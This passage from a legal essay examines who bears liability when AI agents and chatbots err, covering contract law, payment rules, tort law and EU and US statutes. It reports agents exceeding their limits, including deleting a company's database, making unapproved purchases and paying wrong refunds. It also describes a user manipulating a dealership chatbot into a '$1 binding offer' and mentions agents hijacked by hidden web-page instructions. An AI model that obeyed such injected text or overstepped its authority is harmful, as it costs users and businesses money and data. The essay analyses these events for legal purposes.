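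The overpayments grow by $330,000 an hour. They would use up the retailer's $1 million in cash after about three hours and exceed its $3 million in net assets after about nine. If the payment company stopped paying once the cash had gone, the loss would end at roughly $1 million. The retailer might then be unable to pay its staff, but it would still own more than it owed. The loss could reach the full $3.96 million only if the payment company or a bank kept advancing money. The retailer would then owe about $960,000 more than it owned, unless it could recover at least that much.

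An average hides most of this. If such a night happens once in a hundred years, it raises the expected annual cost by $39,600, from $288,000 to about $328,000. A manager who looked only at that figure would conclude that the agent had become 14 percent more expensive.

The example depends on a poorly protected system. A payment company that refused any refund larger than the original purchase would stop this error at the first customer, and a daily spending limit would cap the loss. Neither safeguard would prevent many of the 400 ordinary errors, because each is small and looks legitimate.

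Several firms can also suffer their worst losses at the same time. Hua and colleagues describe providers that deploy many instances of one agent, each serving different users. If 100 retailers of the same size used the same refund agent and one update introduced the fault at all of them, they would lose about $396 million in total. Employees at 100 separate shops are unlikely to start making the same mistake on the same evening. A provider that had agreed to cover such losses would face all the claims at once.

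### Cases near the boundary

Some errors, such as a chatbot's promise, do not fit neatly into either category. In December 2023, Chris Bakke told the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a Californian car dealership, to agree with anything the customer said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then got it to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

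That promise was almost certainly not binding, because a contract needs an offer that a reasonable person would take seriously, and Bakke had dictated the "binding" part himself. No court ruled on it, and the operators soon shut the chatbot down. If the promise had been binding, the chatbot's text alone would have changed the dealership's legal position, and Bakke could have claimed in contract without showing that he had relied on the promise to his detriment.

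BMW Toronto's chatbot, "Quinn", made a more believable offer in 2026. Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his car back to the dealership, and Quinn offered him C$27,162.79 by text message. *Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot* (Harris, 2026) reports that he was satisfied with the price. According to The Drive, he did not know that Quinn was a chatbot. The dealership had intended to pay C$20,000, and said the chatbot had confused the amount Giacomelli still owed on his car loan with the purchase price. It withdrew the offer, then reinstated it after the Canadian broadcaster CBC got in touch.

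Giacomelli had a much better argument than Bakke because the price was high but not ridiculous, and he had done nothing to trick the chatbot. Even so, the error was slower and easier to contain than an agent's payment would have been. An employee spotted it before any money changed hands, and the dealership could decide whether to honour one offer, knowing exactly what it would cost. A chatbot's promise can therefore have the same legal effect as an action, but more slowly.

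Mistakes in text that other software executes are easier to classify, as errors of action. The command that deleted PocketOS's data was only text, and Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API treated it the same as a command from a person or an automated script. Suppose the retailer keeps its chatbot but adds a small program that reads each answer and pays a refund whenever it finds the words "refund approved". The chatbot produces the same sentences as before, but its mistakes are now errors of action. The supplier may still call the product a chatbot, but an insurer or a court can learn very little about the risk from that name.

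A chatbot may suggest a command that deletes files, and a person may run it. The damage can be as bad as PocketOS's, but the mistake is still an error of statement because the person chose to act on the text.

The hardest case is a person who approves each step without reading it. At a minute each, 40,000 refunds would take about 670 hours a month, or the working time of roughly four full-time employees. If the retailer gives the job to one person, each refund will get a quick glance at best. That employee would probably miss a $60 refund outside the policy, since noticing it requires knowing the policy and the customer's order, but would probably catch a $6,000 refund for a shirt. Careless approval therefore does little to reduce the ordinary monthly loss but may prevent a disastrous one. If the employee presses "approve all", the approval prevents neither, and the system is effectively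 an agent.

### A difference of kind or of degree

These cases suggest that agents and chatbots differ mostly in degree, according to how good a chance a person has to catch an error before it takes effect. A chatbot carries some of an agent's risk when a customer follows every answer blindly, and an agent is not much more dangerous than a chatbot when a careful employee checks every step. The size of the loss does not separate the two either. Wolf River Electric blames false statements for losses of $24.7 million in a single year, while a purchase Fowler had not approved cost $31.43.

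This difference is one of degree, but the law distinguishes more sharply between chatbot and agent errors. A misrepresentation claim fails unless the claimant relied on the false statement, whereas a mistaken payment raises other questions, such as whether the agent had authority to make it and whether the recipient can keep the money.

The agent also changes who has to bring the claim. When the chatbot misinforms a customer, the customer has to pursue the retailer, and many never do. After the agent's worst night, the retailer has to try to recover the money from 667 customers, some of whom will already have spent it.

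## When an agent's mistaken purchase or payment is binding

When an AI agent buys the wrong thing, the person or business that deployed it will usually have to pay. The seller received an ordinary order from a real account and did nothing wrong. US courts cannot make the software itself pay damages, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), which reports an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law.

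Whether the contract is binding is a separate issue from whether the buyer can get the money back. A bank may reverse a card payment while the buyer still owes the seller the price. Someone who pays a stranger by mistake may have a good claim against the stranger even if the bank refuses to help.

### Authority

A legal agent must agree to act for a principal and under the principal's control, and software can't give that agreement. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US case law that judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

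A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the principal for disobeying instructions, or the other party for claiming authority the agent lacked. Neither can recover compensation from software. The rules on human agents are still useful because courts may borrow them to decide when an AI agent's order binds its user.

An agent's act normally binds the principal if the agent had actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. Apparent authority covers what the other side reasonably believes the agent may do, because of something the principal has said or done. Suppose a shop tells its buyer to spend no more than $5,000 per order, but she places an $8,000 order with a supplier who has dealt with her for years and doesn't know about the limit. She had apparent authority but not actual authority, so the shop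 must pay.

Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), a law firm's analysis, gives the example of a customer who asks an AI tool for running shoes under $100, and the tool buys a pair for £250. The shoe shop sees only an order from the customer's account with a valid card. By analogy with apparent authority, the customer has to pay, because she gave the tool the means to place orders that looked like hers. If the tool had told the shop her price limit, the shop could hardly claim it believed she wanted to spend £250.

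Treating the agent as a tool gives the same result more simply, since the order is then the customer's own. The two approaches could give different results when an agent does something far outside its task. If an agent with access to a grocery account orders a boat, the boat dealer may struggle to show that the customer did anything to suggest she wanted one. But if the agent is treated as her tool, she is bound unless another rule releases her. Blycha and colleagues list the legal position of an AI agent that exceeds its authority among the questions courts answer slowly and after the event, if at all.

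### The US statute on electronic agents

The main US statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws completed in 1999 and every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without an individual's review. An AI agent appears to fit this definition.

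Under Section 14, in the version on the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction* page, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments extend this to acts of the person's electronic agent, such as a computer that orders goods when stock runs low.

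The drafters wrote in 1999 that software might one day learn from experience and act autonomously. They suggested that courts could then interpret UETA's definition of an electronic agent accordingly, but did not explain what should change. Under UETA, a customer cannot escape a purchase merely because a machine made it, but she keeps any other defence she has under ordinary contract law.

New York has its own statute, which does not mention electronic agents. The federal E-SIGN Act does, but it upholds their contracts only if their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound", a question that agency and contract law must answer. Proskauer also finds a weakness in UETA's comments, which trace the intention behind an automated contract to the "programming and use" of the machine. Now a provider often programs the agent and a customer uses it, and their interests may conflict,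 for instance if the provider has built a shopping agent to favour a partner's products. Proskauer doubts that such a modest conflict would let the customer shift liability to the provider.

### The right to undo an error

UETA's section 10 gives individuals a limited right to undo mistakes. Suppose a customer types 100 mugs instead of 10 into a retailer's automated sales agent, and it charges her without asking her to confirm. She can cancel the order if she promptly tells the retailer about the error, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the mugs, and has not used or benefited from them. The retailer's terms cannot take this right away, but it exists only where the electronic agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, so she would not have it if the agent had shown her a confirmation screen.

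Now suppose that the customer asks her own shopping agent for 10 mugs and it orders 100. According to the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, the right covers only errors that individuals make, and an electronic agent's error is a "system error", which the general law of mistake usually governs. However, Stern and Greenwood argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that the section lets customers reverse an agent's own mistakes if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct them. They advise providers to let customers review purchases first.

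The advice is sensible, but the legal argument is doubtful. Although official comments do not bind courts, the statute itself also refers to an error "made by the individual". The seller may also have provided an adequate confirmation screen, which the customer's agent clicked through.

Under section 10, if two companies agree on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that company can also avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it. For example, a supplier might agree to query any order more than twice the usual size. If it ships 5,000 units without asking, a buyer whose agent should have ordered 500 has a good argument for undoing the order. The supplier could reply that the section covers only errors in transmission, and that the agent sent the number it had settled on. The comments weaken that reply, because they include the case of a buyer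 who types 1,000 when she means 100. Stern and Greenwood call the practical effect of these rules "largely untested".

### Paris, France or Paris, Texas

Stern and Greenwood give the example of a customer who needs to attend a conference in Paris, Texas, but whose agent books a trip to Paris, France. Suppose the hotel costs $1,400 and is non-refundable. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, she can escape the contract for a one-sided mistake only if she satisfies four conditions.

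1. The mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract. She assumed that the hotel was in the right city, so this is probably easy.
2. It had a material effect that hurt her. She would pay $1,400 for a room some 5,000 miles from her conference.
3. She did not bear the risk of the mistake. The provider's terms might put that risk on her, and a court might hold that anyone who uses an AI agent knows it can go wrong.
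4. The hotel knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or it would be unconscionable to enforce the contract.

She probably fails the fourth condition, because the hotel received a normal booking at its normal price, which isn't unconscionable. The third condition could matter even more in the long run, because if courts decided that all users accept the risk of their agents' errors, the law of mistake would protect almost none of them.

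Stern and Greenwood then suppose that the agent leaves a note saying the guest is coming for a cryptocurrency conference in Paris, Texas. A clerk who read the note would have reason to suspect a mistake, which would make the customer's case much stronger. If only the hotel's booking software processed the note, it is less clear that the hotel had reason to know of the mistake.

If a chatbot had recommended the French hotel, the contract would still bind the customer, but she would have had to book the room herself, and the booking page would presumably have shown that the hotel was in France.

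Ordinary cancellation rights may help her more than the law of mistake. US rules generally let passengers who book directly with an airline at least a week before departure cancel within 24 hours of booking without penalty. Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. That right would cover the surplus mugs but not hotel bookings for specific dates.

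### The UNCITRAL model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template for national legislation, so it has no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide that explicitly addresses AI systems whose output is not fully predictable.

Under article 7, the parties can agree on who an automated system's actions are attributed to. If they have not, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to take them, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The customer in the Paris example would almost certainly be the user, even though someone else runs the software. The model law does not affect any claim she has against the provider.

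Article 8 prevents the other side from relying on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The article is optional because some negotiators thought existing law was enough. In the Paris example, the note to the hotel would again be the user's best evidence. She might still lose if a court asked whether she could have expected errors in general, rather than this particular booking. On that reading, the article would protect users less as AI agents' mistakes became more widely known.

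Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that over 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's earlier model law on electronic commerce, and that a new Commonwealth text should help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's later texts. Businesses can also deal with the problem by contract, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for them in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 version.

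### Quoine v. B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether a contract made by two computer programs is binding when any human would have seen that something had gone wrong.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that others had someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program set these offers using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders for trades between the cryptocurrencies ether and bitcoin. Staff received no warning because the relevant alert was off.

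Over the next six days the existing orders ran down. On 19 April, because the market was thin, Quoine's platform wrongly flagged two customers, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, as at risk of being unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which eventually came from B2C2, a trading firm whose own software had run out of market prices to work from. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback selling price of 10 bitcoin per ether for that situation, far above the market rate of about 0.04.

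B2C2 sold 309 ether in 13 trades for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price of about 12 bitcoin. Quoine's platform did not check whether the buyers could pay, and one of them, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms described a completed order as irreversible.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake, but only if that side behaved unconscionably. In an earlier Singapore case involving human buyers, an online shop accidentally listed laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66 in 2003, and six people ordered more than 1,600 of them. The courts found that the buyers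 had known about the error, so the shop did not have to deliver the printers.

No human at B2C2 knew about its trades until they were over. Four of the five judges therefore looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether, when he wrote the software, he knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They also considered anything he learned between then and the trades, so traders who discover a fault and leave the software running cannot rely on their earlier ignorance.

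Boonen passed this test. He had included the fallback mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in extreme conditions, and he had twice lowered the price. He did not know about Quoine's password problem. The majority also held that the buyers had wrongly assumed the platform would not fail, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract, since both sides' programs had worked as designed. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim but defeated a separate claim that it had held the bitcoin in trust.

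Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen had in effect answered that question at 6.15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", thought it unrealistic to ask what a programmer had known, months earlier, about a mistake that had not yet happened.

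The majority's approach gives traders more certainty. Before Quoine cancelled the trades, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. If courts readily undid automated trades, those later buyers could not be sure their purchases would stand. Mance answered that a judge could refuse to cancel a trade if cancelling it would harm innocent third parties. However, the majority's approach gave B2C2 an enormous windfall that nobody had bargained for.

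### When no programmer foresaw the step

The majority's test depends on the software being deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. A programmer who writes "if there are no prices, sell at 10" has made a decision that a court can examine. Nobody writes such a rule for a typical AI agent, which works out its own steps. The trial judge in the Quoine case expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

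Suppose a retailer's pricing agent lists a $2,000 sofa for $20, and another company's purchasing agent orders 50 overnight. A human placing that order would suspect an error, as the printer buyers did. But the people who built and ran the purchasing agent had never thought about sofa prices, so on a literal reading of the majority's test they did not know of the mistake, and the retailer loses $99,000. A company could then profit from mistakes that its own staff would not have been allowed to exploit.

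A court might instead look at the agent's records. Many agents write out some reasoning before they act, and the log might contain a remark that the price looks like a mistake. The same remark in an employee's email would be strong evidence that the company knew about the mistake, but it is less clear that a company knows what its software wrote if no one read it. A rule that treated the log's contents as the company's knowledge might encourage companies to keep fewer logs.

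Mance's test seems to suit AI agents better because it doesn't require a programmer to have foreseen anything. UNCITRAL's article 8 similarly depends on what the other side could reasonably be expected to have known. UNCITRAL also considered a general rule on the state of mind behind automated actions, but left the matter to judges. Courts outside Singapore can choose either test, since the decision does not bind them. The choice matters most for obvious errors. Neither test would help the customer whose agent booked a normally priced hotel in the wrong Paris.

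### Is the payment unauthorised?

Regulation E, a federal rule, gives US consumers strong protection against unauthorised transfers from their bank accounts, including those made by debit card. A consumer who promptly reports a stolen card usually loses no more than $50. But a transfer counts as unauthorised only if another person starts it without the consumer's actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. It does not count if the consumer gave that person the card, password or other means of access, unless the consumer has already told the bank that the person may no longer use it. According to the official commentary, this exclusion applies even if the person exceeds the consumer's instructions.

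A customer who gave an agent access to her account will therefore struggle to argue that its mistaken transfer was unauthorised. Either the agent is her tool and she started the transfer herself, or the provider started it using access she had given it. She will also struggle to argue that the transfer was "incorrect", another kind of error under Regulation E, because the bank did what the instruction required.

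Her position is better if a criminal hijacked the agent, for instance with instructions hidden on a web page. She never gave the criminal access, and US regulators have taken the view that access details obtained by fraud do not count as details the consumer handed over. A bank might still argue that the payment came from the agent she had given access.

Credit cards have separate rules that raise a similar problem. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company gave a pilot its fuel card for certain flights, and he used it to buy about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court held the company liable because handing over the card had given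 him apparent authority. A person who saves a card in an account and logs an AI agent into it has arguably handed over the card in much the same way.

Cardholders can also dispute a charge through their bank under the card network's rules, a process known as a chargeback. The usual grounds include fraud, goods that never arrived or did not match their description, and charges for the wrong amount. Operator's $31.43 egg purchase for Geoffrey Fowler fits none of these well, since the shop sold what it had advertised at the price it had displayed. If an agent orders the same games console five times, the charges are not duplicates in the usual sense either, because the shop processed five separate orders. A shop may still accept a return to keep a customer happy.

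In 2025, Visa and Mastercard launched programmes for purchases by AI agents, meant to help merchants recognise legitimate agents. Some newer payment systems add a signed record of what the customer allowed. Better records could help a customer whose agent broke a clear spending limit, but they could also help a shop prove that she had enrolled the agent and let it buy things. In 2026, Anthropic told investors that the binding effect of agents' actions was unclear. That October, Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?* (2026) described the legal protections as "murky".

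Regulation E does not protect business accounts. When a business makes electronic transfers, US state law generally lets its bank treat a payment order as the business's own if the order passed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the bank and the business had agreed on. The hypothetical retailer's refund agent uses the retailer's own credentials, so its orders would pass. The retailer, not its bank, would bear the $3.96 million loss from the agent's worst night unless it could recover money from its customers.

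### Getting a mistaken payment back

Someone who pays money by mistake can generally recover it from the recipient, even if the payer was careless. The recipient has a defence if the money was already owed, and may have one if they spent it in good faith. The most famous recent case involves people who made an error while using confusing software.

In August 2020 Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Staff had to tick three boxes in the payment software to keep the principal from going out too, but they ticked only one. Three people approved the transaction. Citibank sent almost $900 million of its own money, roughly what Revlon still owed. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million.

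In February 2021 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money Citibank had sent them by mistake. Under New York's "discharge for value" rule, a creditor who receives money it is owed does not have to return the money if it had no notice of the mistake and did nothing to cause it. Furman thought the lenders had reasonably believed that Citibank was repaying the loan, partly because such a large mistake by a sophisticated bank seemed so unlikely.

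An appeals court reversed his decision in September 2022. The loan was not due until 2023, so the lenders had no right to the money yet. The warning signs, including the lack of any notice of early repayment and Revlon's poor finances, would also have led a reasonable investor to ask questions.

Neither ruling depended on whether a person or a program had made the mistake, so similar reasoning should apply to an AI agent's payments. The retailer has a strong claim against the customers who received $6,000 for returning a $60 shirt, because it owed each of them only $60 and the error was obvious. To keep its debts from exceeding its assets, it would have to recover about $962,000 by getting full repayment from 162 of the 667 customers. But it would have no cash in the meantime. The retailer is very unlikely to recover the ordinary $60 errors, because pursuing each one would cost more than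 $60 and an innocent customer may have spent the money.

Delay makes recovery harder even for very large errors. In May 2021 the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com meant to refund A$100 to a customer in Melbourne but sent about A$10.5 million, after an employee apparently typed an account number into the amount field. By the time the company noticed seven months later, much of the money had been moved to other accounts. Some of it was later used to buy a house, which a court ordered sold.

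A deployer may be better off if its agent pays someone more than they are owed than if it buys more than the deployer needs. In the Quoine case, the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected the argument that B2C2 had been unjustly enriched, because valid contracts entitled it to the bitcoin. By contrast, the retailer can demand its $5,940 back because no contract entitles a customer to that sum. If its purchasing agent had spent the same amount on unwanted stock at a fair price, the supplier could normally keep the money.

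### Cryptocurrency

A bank that sends money to the wrong person can ask the receiving bank to return or freeze it. On a public blockchain, the shared record that tracks most cryptocurrencies, usually no company can reverse a completed transfer. Quoine could undo its trades overnight only because it recorded customers' balances in its own database. Some issuers of stablecoins, which aim to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, can freeze their tokens, but they may not act in time.

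The recipient of an irreversible transfer can still have a legal duty to repay it. In *Copytrack v Wall* (2018), a company meant to send an investor its own tokens but sent more valuable ether. A court in British Columbia allowed the company to trace and recover about C$400,000 worth of ether, even though it had already passed to other people.

Lobstar Wilde's builder might have had a similar claim against the stranger who asked for about $320 and received 52 million tokens, since the stranger could hardly have thought the agent meant to send that much. But Copytrack knew whom it had paid. A court order is of little use against an anonymous account whose owner may be in another country and can transfer the tokens again within minutes.

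## Who must compensate people outside the contract

Unlike the business that deploys an AI agent, people outside the contract cannot choose the product, negotiate with the provider or limit what the agent can access. They may not know the agent exists until it causes a loss. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question of who must answer for such harm to consumers "wide open".

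Suppose the hypothetical retailer rents a stockroom above some apartments and lets an agent run its heating and sprinklers. The agent misreads a sensor, turns on the sprinklers and floods the apartments below. The tenants have no contract with the retailer or the provider, so they would have to sue in tort on one or more of four grounds.

| Ground | What the tenants must prove | Who pays | Fit with an agent's mistake |
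|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the flood | Whoever was careless: retailer, provider or both | Good if an obvious safeguard was missing, poor if everyone was careful |
| Vicarious liability | A tort by an employee in the course of their work | The employer | Poor, because software cannot commit a tort |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the flood | Usually the provider | Good in the EU, uncertain in the US |
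| Strict liability for dangerous activities | An abnormally dangerous activity that caused the flood | Whoever carried on the activity | Poor for ordinary business agents |

### Negligence

The tenants could easily show that the retailer owed them a duty of care and that they suffered a kind of damage the law compensates. The dispute would be about whether the retailer or the provider had been careless.

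US courts often compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it and L is the size of the loss.

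If the agent has a 2 percent chance of causing a flood each year, and a flood does $500,000 of damage, the expected harm is $10,000 a year. A device that keeps the sprinklers off unless a smoke detector has sounded costs $4,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.5 percent. It prevents $7,500 of expected harm a year for $4,000, so a retailer that doesn't install it is careless. If the retailer installs the device and the agent causes a flood anyway, the tenants will probably lose if they sue.

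Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for real agents, so lawyers will probably argue from known incidents. Blycha and colleagues contend that, after so many published failures, no responsible director could deploy an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. They add that directors ought to know about agents their staff use without permission, because the practice is widespread. But directors generally owe these duties to their own company, so the tenants could use the argument only as a guide to what a careful business does.

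The tenants also have to show whose carelessness caused the flood. The model's developer, the company that built the heating product and the retailer may blame one another, and they hold most of the records. Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, as the tribunal in Moffatt's case came close to doing. But this inference works best for accidents that rarely happen when people take care, and a provider could argue that agents make mistakes even when everyone is careful.

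### Responsibility as for an employee

If a human caretaker had carelessly turned on the sprinklers, the tenants would not have to show that the retailer itself did anything wrong. Under vicarious liability, employers are liable for torts their employees commit in the course of their work.

Vicarious liability doesn't cover an agent's mistakes because it requires an employee to have committed a tort. Software owes nobody a duty of care, so it can't breach one, and there is no tort for which the retailer could be vicariously liable. A retailer that replaces its caretaker with an agent may therefore leave the tenants with weaker rights, even if the agent makes exactly the same mistake as the caretaker.

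A court could close this gap by holding the deployer liable when an agent does something that would have been careless if a person had done it. This would extend the existing rule considerably, and courts would have to decide when an agent is still doing its job. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a supermarket was not liable for an employee who published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a vendetta rather than his employer's business. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut to finish its task seems more like an employee who does the job badly, and employers are normally liable for the harm such an employee causes.

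An AI system can't be a legal agent, but the company that supplies it can be a legal agent of its customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which Blycha and colleagues cite, a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. The theory depends on the wording of US discrimination statutes, so it would not help the tenants.

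### Product liability

The tenants might instead sue the provider for supplying a defective product. In the United States they would first have to persuade the court that software is a product. They would then usually have to show that its design was defective, and many states require claimants to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. The tenants would therefore face much of the argument about carelessness that product liability is supposed to avoid.

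People harmed by agents may find it easier to bring product liability claims than people harmed by chatbots. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia's product liability claims against Character.AI proceed, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas and expression in its conversations. A command that opens a valve does not express an idea to anyone, so an agent's provider could hardly use that distinction as a defence.

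### Strict liability for dangerous activities

A few activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the harm they cause, even after taking every reasonable precaution. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine, and he had to pay although he had not been careless himself. English judges have since confined the rule to extraordinary uses of land. Sprinklers are an ordinary use, so the tenants could not rely on the rule.

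The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* treats an activity as abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Blasting with explosives qualifies. An AI agent that issues refunds meets neither condition, because it can lose money but is unlikely to injure anyone, and many businesses may soon have one.

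### Losses that tort law leaves out

The tenants can recover in negligence because the flood damaged their belongings. Suppose the water also closes the street for a week, and a café across the road stays dry but loses $15,000 in sales. In most common-law courts the café would get nothing, because its loss is purely economic.

The distinction can be very fine. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workers digging up a road carelessly cut a power cable, and a nearby factory had to stop melting steel. The English Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for metal that the power cut had spoiled in the furnace, and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It refused to award £1,767 for the lost profit on four more batches that the factory would have melted if the power had stayed on.

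Judges worry that without this rule one mistake could lead to claims from an almost unlimited number of people. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes for months, and local businesses lost many of their customers. California's supreme court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover those losses from the gas company through a negligence claim.

Agents with access to money or records mostly cause losses like the café's. A rental firm lost bookings when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database. A customer who had to take a taxi as a result could perhaps claim against the firm in contract, but a negligence claim against PocketOS or the companies behind the agent would probably fail.

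Deleted data is a harder case because courts disagree about whether data is property. New York's highest court held in 2007 that a person can wrongfully take electronic records in much the same way as paper ones. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's supreme court found no trespass when a former employee sent unwanted emails to thousands of Intel staff, because the emails had not damaged the company's computers or stopped them from working properly. An agent that deletes files does more harm than those emails did, though one that only copies files may not.

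Some continental European countries are more generous. France's main tort provision applies to any fault that causes damage, so a French court could compensate the café if the café proved that the flood had directly caused its loss. Germany's main provision is narrower. It protects life, health, property and similar rights, but doesn't cover purely financial loss.

Some outsiders can recover their money without tort law. In the United States, if an agent confuses two account numbers and charges the card of a stranger who never gave it access, the stranger can usually have her bank reverse the charge. The businesses involved then have to argue about who pays.

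### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products, but the new rules may apply to an agent from 2025 if its provider substantially modifies it in 2027.

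The directive counts software as a product, which is uncertain under American law. It covers software however the provider supplies it, including over the internet, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But only individuals can claim compensation under it, and only for certain losses.

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
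| Injury or death, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A tenant's flooded furniture | Yes |
| Property used only for business | No |
| Deleted family photographs | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Deleted data used for business, even if also used privately | No |
| A wrong payment or lost sales, without any of the covered damage | No |

The directive would therefore help the flooded tenants but not the café, PocketOS or its rental firms. It also would not help the retailer recover the $3.96 million its refund agent overpaid.

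The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order the provider to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely but that the technology makes excessively difficult to prove. The provider can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. If the provider is outside the EU, the claimant can often sue the importer instead. A deployer is normally not liable under the directive unless it counts as a manufacturer, for instance because it sells the agent under its own brand or substantially modifies it and then supplies it to others.

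The directive also treats agents and chatbots somewhat differently, because its recitals exclude information from the meaning of "product". In 2021, the EU's top court ruled under the 1985 directive that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product. It had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. A chatbot's provider could argue that a wrong answer is likewise only bad information, though the claimant would reply that the chatbot itself is software. That argument would be of little help to the provider of the sprinkler agent.

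In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The directive would have done little for the café's owner, since national law would still have decided which losses deserve compensation.

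### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI autonomously caused the claimant's alleged harm.

The retailer therefore could not escape liability by arguing in a Californian court that the agent had opened the sprinklers by itself. But AB 316 preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The retailer could still argue that no careful business would have expected the agent to misread the sensor, or that the provider was to blame.

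AB 316 does not make anyone liable without fault or decide how a provider and a deployer should share the damages. It also does not change the rule on pure economic loss, so the café would still have no claim. Its main effect may be to save time by stopping defendants from raising an argument that would often have failed anyway.

### The Federal Trade Commission's position

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, also rejects attempts to blame the software. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026). He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their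 Actions* (2026) presents this as a warning to businesses that use agents, not only to those that develop them.

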